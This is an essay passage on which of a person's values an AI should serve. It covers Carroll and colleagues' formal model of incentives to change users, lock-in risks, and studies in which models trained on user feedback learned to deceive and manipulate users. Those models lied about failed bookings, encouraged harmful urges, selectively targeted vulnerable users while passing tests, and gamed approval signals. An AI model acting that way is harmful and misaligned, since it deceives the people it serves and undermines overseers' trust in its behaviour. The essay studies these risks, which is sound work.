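The starting date would matter much less if extrapolation reached the same result from every starting point. Soares (2022) hopes for something like this in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*. He says it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago, and that locking in today's would be one too. But he thinks that if researchers do their job well, it shouldn't matter who does it, because a good process should reach the same result by different paths. He guesses that extrapolating him alone would differ little, if at all, from extrapolating all of humanity, partly because his extrapolated self might choose to run humanity's extrapolation.

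That reason depends on Soares already caring about fairness and about people choosing their own future. A Roman with the same concerns might let later generations decide, and the date of the snapshot would then do little harm, but a Roman who cared mainly about the glory of Rome might not let them.

A defender of convergence can say that if an AI extrapolated the values of the Romans, the result would not be Roman values as we know them. With more facts and arguments, Romans might have rejected slavery and gladiatorial games, so preserving their extrapolated values could be quite safe. A sceptic expects people from different periods and cultures to still have very different values however long they reflect, and suspects that anyone who expects Romans to become modern liberals has built that answer into the method.

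History can't show what a Roman would have concluded on reflection, because conquest, migration and new religions changed Rome's values along with argument. The same problem undermines a favourite argument on the other side, which is that almost everyone now condemns slavery. That agreement might owe as much to which societies won wars and grew rich as to reflection. Researchers also couldn't test an extrapolation method simply by running it on a model of a Roman and checking for modern values. If they kept adjusting the method until it gave modern answers, they would have made the present the starting date.

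In the comments on Soares's post, one reader denied that all human values converge on reflection. More fundamentally, the reader argued that there is no neutral way to extrapolate even one person. Preferences about how to extrapolate are themselves preferences, so whoever chooses the method influences the result. A defender replied that human brains are very similar, that people already agree on much of morality, and that they can bargain over the rest. The defender expected agreement on whether to enslave people, but not on chocolate or vanilla ice cream, where individuals can live differently.

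The defender's distinction helps, because even partial convergence could make the date much less important. But similar brains are only modest evidence of similar conclusions, and the record of past agreement has the problem just described. Yudkowsky did not assume convergence. In 2004 he thought different initial procedures might settle into different stable results, each the best by its own criterion, and he was content with this as long as people liked living in the world that resulted. In *The Meaning of Right*, he says that two people who disagree might be much closer if they knew all the facts and had a million years to think, but adds, "Or it might not."

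If extrapolated values converge only partially, each generation has a reason to want the starting date to be its own. People who deeply value commitments they acquired by historical accident would not want an AI to start from their ancestors, whose extrapolated values might lack those commitments. They might care much less about commitments their descendants have yet to acquire. *CEV*, an essay critical of the proposal, argues that the choice of which minds to include is arbitrary, so the output is arbitrary too. The same objection applies to including only people alive on a particular day, unless their extrapolated selves would choose to correct that restriction.

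Alice in January and Alice in June have far more in common than a Roman and a modern American, so extrapolating their values is more likely to give the same result. But if by June she has come to value long dinners above a long life, the AI would have to determine whether the Alice of January would have accepted that change after enough thought. If she would have, extrapolating from either date gives the same result. If not, the AI still has to choose which date to start from.

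## What happens if an AI serves the person's values as they become?

An assistant that always serves Alice as she is at the time seems to avoid the problem of choosing a date, but changing her can then count as success, as with the programmer whom an AI alters to want iron atoms. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model that shows when an AI does best by changing the person.

### The formal model

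The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that makes decisions one after another. In the ordinary version, the world starts in a state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives that step a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps, where H is called the horizon.

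A single reward function can't describe someone whose evaluations change, so Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, and call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. Each action can change both the world and the person. The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of reaching a given new world state and cognitive state together. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R(s, a, s′; θ), which also scores steps taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. If Alice eats a burger in June, her June and January reward functions give that step different numbers.

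Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. Where some policy is best by all of them, the designer can simply use it. Otherwise the designer has to decide which cognitive state scores each step. Three of the possible rules follow the person:

- *Real-time reward* scores each step by the person's cognitive state at that step. The AI maximises the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) over all steps t.
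- *Final reward* scores every step, including the earliest, by the person's cognitive state at the end. The AI maximises the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H).
- *Myopic reward* scores only the current step, by the current cognitive state, and ignores everything later.

Training a recommender system on clicks over a long series of recommendations is close to using real-time reward. People rate a chatbot's reply after reading it, so it may already have influenced them. Carroll and colleagues regard training on such ratings as similar to using final reward if each word of the reply counts as a step, and to using myopic reward if the whole reply counts as one step.

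Carroll and colleagues also define when a rule rewards influence. Their inaction baseline is how the person would have developed had the AI done nothing. A rule creates an *influence incentive* if every best policy under it makes the person develop differently from that baseline. This includes changes the AI doesn't aim at, as when a designer rewards an AI purely for acting at random and its behaviour happens to alter people. Earlier definitions left out such side effects, but they include them because the person changes either way.

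### Bob and the conspiracy content

In the paper's main example, a recommender system can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. By his natural values, a step with the content scores −100 and a step without it scores 10. By his altered values, the scores are 100 and −100.

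The situation is normatively ambiguous. Natural Bob wants the system never to show him the content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. Converted Bob wants it always to show him the content, even if he were to lose interest. The totals for the two policies are:

| Steps planned | Real-time reward, always show | Real-time reward, never show | Final reward, always show | Final reward, never show |
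|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | 300 | 30 |

Mixing the two actions scores less than the better of these policies in every row.

Under real-time reward, Bob still has his natural values when he first sees the content, so the first step scores −100. By the second step he has changed, and the content scores 100. Over two steps these cancel out, so the system does better by leaving him alone, which scores 10 per step. Over three steps it does better by converting him, and each further step widens the gap by 90 points. Natural Bob's objection is as strong as before, but a longer period gives the system more steps to offset it.

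Under final reward, converting Bob scores higher than doing nothing, even when the plan has only one step. If the system shows him the content, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores the outcome at 100. If it does nothing, he remains natural Bob and scores the outcome at 10. Natural Bob would score the conversion at −100, but final reward doesn't count that score because Bob has changed before the scoring.

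A system that maximizes myopic reward leaves natural Bob alone, because that earns a reward of 10, while showing him conspiracy content earns −100. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it shows him the content at every step, which keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

An AI can influence people without trying to persuade them. Carroll and colleagues also describe a version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person initially prefers carrying plates, but doing a task makes them like it more. Each soup takes three onions and only one plate, so a person who likes carrying onions gets to do their preferred task more often. Under either real-time or final reward, the robot therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives up and starts carrying onions. The robot does this without deceiving the person,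 who ends up enjoying the game more.

### How far ahead the AI plans

To find out how general this problem is, Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a simplified class of cases in which nothing happens by chance. The person starts in the first of two possible cognitive states. They move to the second only if the AI takes a particular action at a particular point, and they can never go back.

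The theorem compares two long-run averages of real-time reward per step: the best the AI can achieve if it never changes the person, and what it can achieve after changing them. If the second average is higher by any fixed margin, every best policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough.

This happens because changing someone lowers the AI's reward once but raises it at every later step. Suppose that changing Alice displeases her enough to lose the AI 1,000 points, then earns it one extra point a day because she is easier to please. The AI gains overall if its plan runs longer than about 1,000 days. If she objected ten times as strongly, the plan would need to be about ten times as long, but for any finite objection, a long enough plan would still favor influencing her.

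The theorem doesn't apply if the changed person is no easier to satisfy. It also doesn't strictly cover Bob's case, because he returns to his natural state when the system does nothing, though the arithmetic follows the same pattern. The theorem doesn't imply that the change is bad. A music teacher who gives a pupil a lasting love of Bach could meet the condition as easily as a manipulative app.

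The theorem might be a reason to keep the horizon short, and a short horizon does remove some kinds of influence. An AI that plans two steps ahead can't discover a ten-step campaign of persuasion during training. In Bob's case, two steps are also too few for the AI to make up for what it loses by converting him.

But a short horizon also leaves out the later harms of influence, as in the paper's example of clickbait. A misleading headline gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned, so they get less out of later recommendations. A system that plans one step ahead ignores the later loss and serves clickbait, while one that plans further ahead mostly serves ordinary news. Under real-time reward, the best plan for a fixed number of steps still ends with clickbait, because there are no later steps where the user's disillusionment could lower the total. A system that looks more than one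 step ahead and replans at every step never reaches a last step, so it keeps serving news. Final reward, the rule that treats Bob worst, does well here. It also favours news throughout, because clickbait would leave the user disillusioned by the time they do the scoring.

Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait. But a longer horizon may make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as building an addictive habit, which takes many steps. They also construct an artificial case in which adding one step to the plan always switches whether influence is the best strategy. A designer therefore can't rely on a fixed horizon to prevent all unwanted influence.

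Designers may also be mistaken about how far ahead their system plans. In 2016, YouTube chose each video according to how long it expected the user's whole session to last. The length of a session depends on every video that follows, although the system looks myopic because it picks only one at a time. Each time a company deploys such a system, records the results and retrains it, the system gets better at picking videos that lead to long sessions. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining produces the same policy as planning the whole session in advance. They caution that real recommenders also filter and reorder their choices, and that nobody has yet studied how much this weakens the effect.

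### Could the person simply be part of the world?

A reader who knows Markov decision processes may suspect that the problem comes from modeling the person separately from the world. If the state of the world included Bob's cognitive state, a single reward function could account for it, and the usual mathematics would give the best policy.

Carroll and colleagues agree that this rewriting is possible, and they prove that it works for any rule that scores whole histories. The designer includes the history so far in the state, gives no reward until the end, and then gives the score that the rule assigns to the full history. Real-time reward needs only the current cognitive state, not the history. But the designer must already have chosen a rule, because the single reward function has to contain a number for the step that converts Bob, and natural Bob and converted Bob disagree about what that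 number should be. The designer can use the number given by Bob's current cognitive state, but that means choosing real-time reward, and the original problem remains until the designer chooses some number.

Some people might still accept real-time reward and say the AI ought to convert Bob, because if the numbers are right, conversion gives him one bad experience and many good ones. Carroll and colleagues reply with a case in which real-time reward favors influencing a person even though she would rather be left alone both before and after she changes. In her first cognitive state, she scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In her second, she scores them at 25 and 20. Influence moves her into the second state and keeps her there, where both scores are higher. Over three steps, leaving her alone earns 15 points, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns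 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

Ranking 45 above 15 assumes that a point means the same thing to both versions of her and that it makes sense to add the points together. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Natural Bob can't fix the problem by objecting more strongly. If he could raise his penalty to match the length of the plan, converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep raising their numbers forever.

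This reply does not refute real-time reward, because people often compare their present and future selves. For example, they start a training course they expect to hate because they think they will be glad of it later. But a designer who relies on such comparisons needs some evidence that the scores share a scale, and clicks or thumbs-up ratings do not provide it.

### Language models trained on user feedback

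Carroll and colleagues worked with small invented examples, which left open whether training would produce this sort of behaviour in practice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using language models that are now old and small, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They had the model talk to simulated users, played by other language models, who rated each conversation positive or negative. They trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

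The conversations came from four kinds of situation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing, and the model learned to encourage those urges because users rated it well for doing so. In the second, users asked for a booking, and the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip, for instance by questioning the weather. In the third, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them went ahead. In the fourth, users asked political questions, and the model learned to agree with even extreme views. Safety training had made the model behave well almost everywhere at the start, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

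The researchers then made most of the simulated therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and gave them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

The researchers tried two ways to prevent the problem. First, they mixed ordinary safety data into the training, up to three-quarters of the total. This improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce harmful advice to the therapy users. Second, they had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This helped in some situations, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying and instead more often discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

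These experiments are good evidence that training on feedback can produce manipulation without anyone intending it, but weaker evidence that such training leads an AI to change people's values. The therapy users already wanted to do harmful things, and the booking users were missing a fact. The smoking conversations come closest to Bob's case, because the model changed what users did, and that changed their later ratings. But the simulation assumed that users who took the harmful action would enjoy it, which the researchers call unrealistic.

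The conversations were also only one or two turns long. The researchers tried training over ten turns, but it was too unstable to produce much more harm than the short versions. So the experiments do not test the theorem's main prediction, which concerns long horizons. The users were simulated too, so some of what Williams and colleagues observed could depend on the particular models that gave the ratings. *LOGIGEN* (2026), which describes training AI agents on generated tasks, warns that an agent can become too specialised to the wording of the language model that plays the user. More varied simulated users reduced that problem.

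Later work has found similar behaviour in other settings. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised language models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful.

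Meta has since run a test on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart emoji, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the predicted hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger weight alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live comparison with at least a million prompts for each version, the small weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger weight by 28%.

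The chatbot became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score fell by 4% with the small weight and 16% with the larger one. It also began saying goodbye too often. People tend to give hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. With the larger weight, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to users who hadn't finished.

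*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving chatbots already in public use, reports a similar pattern. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The developers concluded that such signals were unsuitable for direct training and used them only as an extra score when choosing among candidate replies. The timing also matters for the formal model, because a rating given at the end comes from the person after any change the conversation has caused, much as in final reward.

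The extra goodbyes do not show that the chatbot changed what anyone valued. It learned to produce the signal without the good conversation that the signal was supposed to indicate. Better measurement could in principle correct that, but it would not help Bob, whose ratings are accurate at every step. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes replacing a recommender system's learned model of users' reactions with the reactions themselves. In live tests, this raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for the learned model. The report argues that real feedback reduces the risk of gaming because it directly reflects what users prefer. That may be true of tricks like the repeated goodbyes, but real feedback leaves the incentive to change users' preferences in place. A system trained on real reactions is also closer to real-time reward than one trained on a fixed prediction of them.

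None of these studies trained a language model over many conversations with the same people and then measured whether those people's values had changed. Companies have trained models on short-term approval, and the results fit the general worry about feedback. But the support is still mainly mathematical for the danger that Bob's example illustrates most clearly, that an AI might accept a person's displeasure now to make them easier to please later.

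### Reasons to follow the person anyway

Real-time reward is intuitively appealing because the person living through each moment is the one who judges it. Alice in June will eat the dinner, and if she now cares more about long evenings with friends than about a long life, she has to spend those evenings at home if the assistant keeps refusing. The same reasoning gives weight to Alice in August, who may be ill because of what she ate in June. It supports counting each version of her for the part of life she lives, rather than giving complete control to whichever version is speaking.

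A second reason to serve the person's current values is autonomy. Adults don't normally need permission from their earlier selves to change their minds, and a human assistant who kept citing an old instruction would soon seem overbearing. Alice's case is harder than most because she asked in advance to be refused. Choosing to bind herself was also an exercise of autonomy, so autonomy doesn't settle whether the AI should follow her January request or her June one. It more clearly supports following her current wishes in the many areas where she never tried to bind herself.

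Final reward is appealing because people can also grow, and they often judge better in retrospect, once they have more experience. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa. An AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores being urged at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once exercise has given her energy, she scores being urged at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

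These are the same numbers as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to urge Diana on and the recommender to leave Bob alone, though some would leave Diana alone too, since she may have a good reason to rest. No rule that uses only the numbers can urge Diana on and leave Bob alone. Real-time reward over three or more steps and final reward both give the answer many people want for Diana, so their failure with Bob doesn't show that they are always wrong. To treat the two cases differently, a designer would need information that isn't in the numbers, such as how each change comes about.

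If an AI refused to follow any change it had helped cause, it might have very few of the person's preferences left to follow. *Constructive Alignment* argues that AI systems can't avoid influencing preferences and that this influence isn't bad in itself. People often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they were unsure beforehand. Even a question's wording can affect the preference someone expresses, so an assistant that asks Alice what she wants may be helping to form her answer. Schools try to develop fairness and self-control in students, and public health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Changing the person may be much of the purpose of an AI tutor or therapist.

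These are strong reasons for an AI to respond to the person who exists now, but much weaker reasons to reward it for how satisfied that person turns out to be. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he has to live with the recommendations he gets, and a system that ignored everything he said would treat him badly. But that doesn't mean anyone should have converted him. Real-time and final reward give an AI the same credit for satisfying a person whether or not it first changed them to make that easier.

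## What happens if an AI serves the person's values as they were?

A snapshot target is attractive mainly because it gives the AI no credit for pleasing a converted Bob, and so no obvious reason to convert him. In the model built by Carroll and colleagues, the equivalent rule is *initial reward*, which scores every step by the cognitive state the person had at the start. The AI maximises the sum of R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀), where θ₀ stays fixed however much the person changes. If natural Bob does all the scoring, the system loses 100 points every time it shows conspiracy content, so no planning horizon is long enough to make converting him worthwhile.

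Developers come close to using initial reward when they train an AI over long conversations to satisfy a fixed model of someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained this way for a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers learn his preferences. They expect the chatbot to encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. The chatbot isn't rewarded for making Charlie easier to please, but it also ignores any second thoughts he has.

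### Bob from the other starting point

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system records his values. By those values, the system scores 300 over three steps if it always shows the content and −300 if it never does, so it shows the content every time. This keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist, when he would have returned to his natural state if the system had done nothing. The system does this even though its objective doesn't specify what he should believe.

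Suppose there is a small chance that Bob recovers anyway, perhaps after a long talk with a friend. He hates the content again and wants the system to stop. A myopic system would stop, because it scores each step by Bob's current values. A system using the initial reward would continue, because Bob's initial values favored showing the content regardless. By the next step, he is a conspiracy theorist again. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in", meaning that an AI unnaturally keeps a person in a particular cognitive state.

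Relearning Bob's values every few months would free him only if he happened to be in his natural state on the day the developers asked what he wanted. If he recovered a week before that day, the old version of the system would already have changed him back. If it has been showing him the content all along, the developers will be asking a conspiracy theorist, and he will ask for more.

Retraining works better when the person dislikes what the AI has done to them, because they will say so when asked, but it fails when they are content with it. Retraining more often doesn't solve this, and it brings the AI closer to serving the person's values as they change rather than as they were.

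### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can also give an AI a reason to change someone's values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He isn't trying to become one, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life.

An assistant that serves Derek's original values pushes him into poetry and keeps him there. Each step he spends as a poet is a success by his original values but scores −10 by his new ones, which adds up to −100 after ten steps and −10,000 after a thousand. The assistant never counts these losses, which grow without limit if he remains a poet. Carroll and colleagues note that each step could also be arbitrarily unpleasant without changing the assistant's best policy.

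Derek's dislike of poetry is a side effect of the assistant giving him what he wanted, but it still counts as an influence incentive. In another of the paper's examples, the AI changes someone's values as a means to an end. A man always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims to. He aims for two and drinks one, which he scores at −1. An AI can make him anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. This scores a perfect 0 by his original values but −5 by his new ones, because he is falling short of his aim and worrying about it.

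The argument for the snapshot went wrong by treating a person's cognitive state only as a way of scoring outcomes. Initial reward removes only the incentive to change people so that they give higher scores. An AI may still change people's wants in order to get the behaviour it needs, because their wants affect how they act. It may also change their wants simply by carrying out their instructions, because people's wants depend partly on what they do.

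Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway, which someone could cite in defense of his assistant. Plenty of people have accepted misery for the sake of their work, but people who choose a hard life can usually give it up when they have had enough. Under initial reward, the assistant treats Derek's decision to stop as another obstacle to overcome.

Parfit discussed a view of rationality close to initial reward, on which people should act on their present aims without giving special weight to later ones. A person who followed this view would check their current aims each time they acted, so Derek could give up poetry as soon as he came to dislike it. Carroll and colleagues find the same result for an AI that replans at every step using the person's current values. It pushes Derek towards poetry at first, then stops once he objects. But if Bob is already a conspiracy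 theorist when the AI starts, it keeps him one, because he never objects.

An AI that maximizes real-time reward converts Bob if it has three steps to do it in, but it leaves Derek alone because the reward includes his later unhappiness. So a designer who switches to a snapshot to protect people like Bob gives up some protection for people like Derek.

### Could a designer choose better values to fix?

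Part of the trouble comes from when the system records Bob's values, since he does well if it records his natural values and badly if it records his altered ones. A designer could instead choose the cognitive state that seems most trustworthy, even if the person doesn't start in it. Carroll and colleagues call this *privileged reward*, which scores every step by one chosen state, θ*. Initial reward is the special case where θ* is the starting state. They class coherent extrapolated volition as a proposal of this kind, along with methods that try to correct people's feedback for cognitive biases.

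Privileged reward can help Bob even if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, provided the designer chooses natural Bob's values. The comparison with Diana showed that the numbers don't determine which values to choose. If the designer chooses badly, the AI will hold the person to the wrong values indefinitely.

Choosing a respectable set of values doesn't solve the other problem. If the designer decides that ambitious Derek is the real Derek, and that his later aversion is just weariness, the assistant still has the same reason to make him a poet, even though becoming one makes him hate it, and the same freedom to ignore how he feels. To avoid this, the privileged values would have to give enough weight to Derek's later experience. Carroll and colleagues accept that there is nothing wrong with privileged reward if the chosen values lead to good behaviour. They object that someone has to get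 those values right in advance for every situation the AI will meet.

A developer may also favor a set of values by accident. Companies collect ratings from many people in many moods, and their models can't fully distinguish these moods. Carroll and colleagues suggest thinking of the result as a fixed mixture that may match no cognitive state anyone could be in. An AI trained on this mixture would have most of the drawbacks of one that serves a person's values at a fixed time.

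### The harm of preventing change

The objections to lock-in so far have been that it leaves people with bad recommendations or unhappy lives. Nora Ammann, whom Carroll and colleagues cite on which value changes are legitimate, argues that preventing a *legitimate change* can also be a harm in itself. A legitimate change is one that an AI should respect and not prevent. For example, someone who takes up music seriously may come to care about things they could barely hear before.

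Ammann's argument starts from a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from taking up such pursuits. Most people would call it authoritarian, even if it kept everyone comfortable. It would subject people to arbitrary power and take away their ability to shape their own lives. Ammann adds that anyone who wants to keep the freedom to take up these pursuits has reason to want it for others too, and that people designing a society without knowing their own place in it would protect that freedom. She also draws on John Stuart Mill's case for liberty. People have often been wrong about what is valuable, so they should act on their best current view while protecting their ability to revise it.

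I find the argument from past error the most persuasive, because it gives even someone who is confident in their present values a reason to object to a snapshot. But it doesn't show that preventing a change of values is always harmful. Someone who keeps a friend out of a cult also prevents one. The argument applies only to legitimate changes, so a designer still needs a way to recognise them.

An AI can keep a person from changing without forbidding anything. In Ammann's example, George asks his assistant what hobby to take up. If the assistant picks whatever best fits the values he already has, he is less likely to discover something he didn't know he could care about. Ammann builds on an account of "value collapse", in which people replace a rich value with an explicit measure and then stop noticing what the measure leaves out. A school that concentrates on grades, for example, may lose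 sight of curiosity. A company that has an AI screen job applications may select more reliably for its stated criteria, but a human reader might have come across an unusual applicant and realised that the criteria were wrong. Ammann claims only that this tends to happen, and she allows that people could write down their values and find other ways to keep noticing mistakes.

An AI could even have a direct incentive to stop a person from discovering new tastes. In the Overcooked example, players come to like whatever task they do. If a player starts out caring only about plates and the robot maximises that initial reward, the robot does worse when the player develops a taste for onions, because the player will then carry fewer plates. Carroll and colleagues describe the player wandering to the far side of the kitchen and deciding to carry an onion back, since it's on the way and would help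 the team's score. The robot has a reason to block the player, even though the change in taste would be harmless and would happen without the robot's help.

### Locking in a whole society

People have had trouble fixing a society's values for long, partly because rulers die and their successors disagree with them. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this and other sources of instability. It defines AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The report covers what would be feasible and says little about how likely anyone is to use AGI to fix a society's values.

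It describes three things a lasting institution would need, including a way to preserve its values accurately. The people who wrote the Bible left too little writing for anyone to know what they would have thought of modern technology, but an institution could store a whole mind, human or artificial, and ask it about each new dilemma. Error-correcting codes and copies in many places would protect the stored mind from damage.

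The institution would also need AI workers that kept to those values, but AI systems have to learn about the world to be useful, and learning might change their aims. The institution could regularly reset them to a tested state and have less experienced copies supervise them. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief them differently and compare their answers. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the institution could keep it away from them, or in the extreme case stop philosophical progress altogether.

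Finally, the institution would have to survive its opponents. If it had military and economic dominance, it could run enough loyal AI systems to watch for rivals and stop them from building dangerous weapons. It wouldn't depend on soldiers or officials who might join a coup.

This fixes values at one point in time, on the largest scale. The safeguards against drift would also suppress changes of mind prompted by good arguments. Forethought acknowledges this, and hopes that many institutions would want to be influenced by reflection. It is less confident that institutions could prevent drift than that they could preserve information or resist opponents, and says it has no argument ruling out every source of drift. It also assumes that people will be able to align AI systems well enough for the task, which they don't yet know how to do.

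Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, lists this claim among the weakest parts of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* is much more detailed, but its evidence is still mostly reasoning about technology that doesn't exist. It makes a good case that past regimes' failure to last is weak evidence about future ones, but it can't show that a real institution would avoid every internal conflict for even a few centuries.

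### Lock-in that nobody plans

A society's values could also become fixed without anyone deciding to preserve them. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could happen because language models learn from people, influence them, and then learn from them again.

In one mathematical model, a group of people and an AI try to estimate an unknown number. At every step, each person takes a noisy measurement and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines the people's views to make its estimate. Each person treats the AI as an independent source, although its estimate is partly based on that person's own earlier opinion.

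The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let N be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the weight the AI gives each person's view, and λ₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's view as much as one's own. Each time confidence passes from the people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is greater than 1, the repeated confidence grows exponentially, while evidence from new measurements grows only linearly. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group is certain to miss the right answer. If the factor is 1 or less, the group is certain to reach it. With 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to make an early error permanent.

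Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so the threshold may be harder to cross than it looks. Fact-checking also works against the loop. The theorem concerns a number with a correct answer, and extending it to moral values requires assuming that people treat an AI's moral opinions as evidence in much the same way, which the model doesn't test.

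The researchers next simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people, whose starting opinions came from Reddit debates, and an authority they consulted. The authority's views came from the group, but the simulated people believed it was an expert. On all four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and most were around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

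This shows that the loop can produce agreement when people are told to trust the authority and receive no new evidence. Since one language model played every part, some of the agreement may also reflect that model's leanings. Qiu and colleagues call for more realistic simulations in which people see new evidence as well as the authority's opinion.

The researchers also looked for the effect in WildChat, a set of 837,989 real conversations between 167,062 users and ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on ideas about morality, politics or religion. They expected variety to fall over time, and to start falling faster whenever a new version of a model, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one.

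The results were mixed. On the main measure, variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data, although other measures gave a different result for one of them. The researchers then followed the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences between individuals. All six measures suggested that new versions reduced variety, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main measure's was not.

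Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might be useful for different tasks, so people bring it different questions while their values stay the same. What people type to a chatbot also doesn't reliably show everything they care about. The data are a good reason to run the randomised experiments the researchers recommend, but they are weak evidence that AI is already locking in anyone's values.

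The AI in this loop keeps learning what people think, but it can still fix their views in place because it learns from people it has already influenced. Retraining failed to free Bob for the same reason. Lock-in is therefore also a risk when an AI serves people's values as they change, and a designer can't avoid it just by updating the AI on their views more often.

### In defence of the snapshot

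The clearest advantage of a snapshot is that it lets people bind themselves when they have good reason to. If Alice's assistant gives in the first time she asks for fast food, her January request achieved nothing. Her claim is stronger than Derek's or Charlie's because she foresaw the disagreement and said how to settle it. But her claim covers only the weak moments she planned for, not new test results or a considered change of heart.

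A snapshot of Alice's values also stays the same if an advertiser, a cult or the AI itself later changes her for the worse, so it provides a standard for judging the change. An AI that follows her values as they change has no such standard unless its designer adds one. This matters most when the AI is powerful and the person is easy to influence.

Forethought suggests that people might also want their societies to make some basic human rights permanent, and that some stability may be needed to stop worse values from being locked in later. An institution could also resist all change except from sources that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

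Defenders can also argue that a snapshot of someone's values may include a wish to change. In January, Alice may want to keep learning and to change her mind when she hears a good argument. If so, an assistant that faithfully serves her January values will help her grow. On this view, a person's deepest values may include views about how the rest should change, which critics of snapshots miss when they treat values as a list of favourite things.

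I think this is the best reply, and it answers much of the worry about George's hobbies. If George values surprise, an assistant that only recommends more of the same serves his present values badly. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles such wishes poorly. Its reward functions score actions and events but can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another, so Derek can't directly express a preference against becoming someone who hates his work. They suggest extending the model to allow this.

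But the reply works only for people who already have the wish. Charlie may not want anyone to question his patterns of thought, and Bob as a conspiracy theorist may regard doubt as a trick. An AI that serves a faithful snapshot of a person's values helps these people least, even though they most need to be able to change.

Even if the person wanted to grow, that wish competes with everything else they valued at the time. Suppose that in January, Alice scores a day of new experiences at 5 and a day of neglecting her health at −20. An assistant serving those values will encourage her to travel, read and meet people, but will steer her away from any friendship likely to lead to long, unhealthy dinners. She can grow only in ways that her January values favor overall, and those values may rule out the changes she would later consider most important.

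Alice could avoid this by giving her wish to grow priority over everything else. But if she tells the assistant to serve whoever she becomes, her snapshot behaves just like an evolving target, and the assistant can again do better by making her easy to please. To prevent that, she has to say which kinds of change should count, for example those that come from experience and argument but not from the assistant's pressure. Her protection then depends on how well she can state those conditions in January and whether the assistant can tell when a change meets them.

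## What would be frozen: a person's answers or their way of reaching answers?

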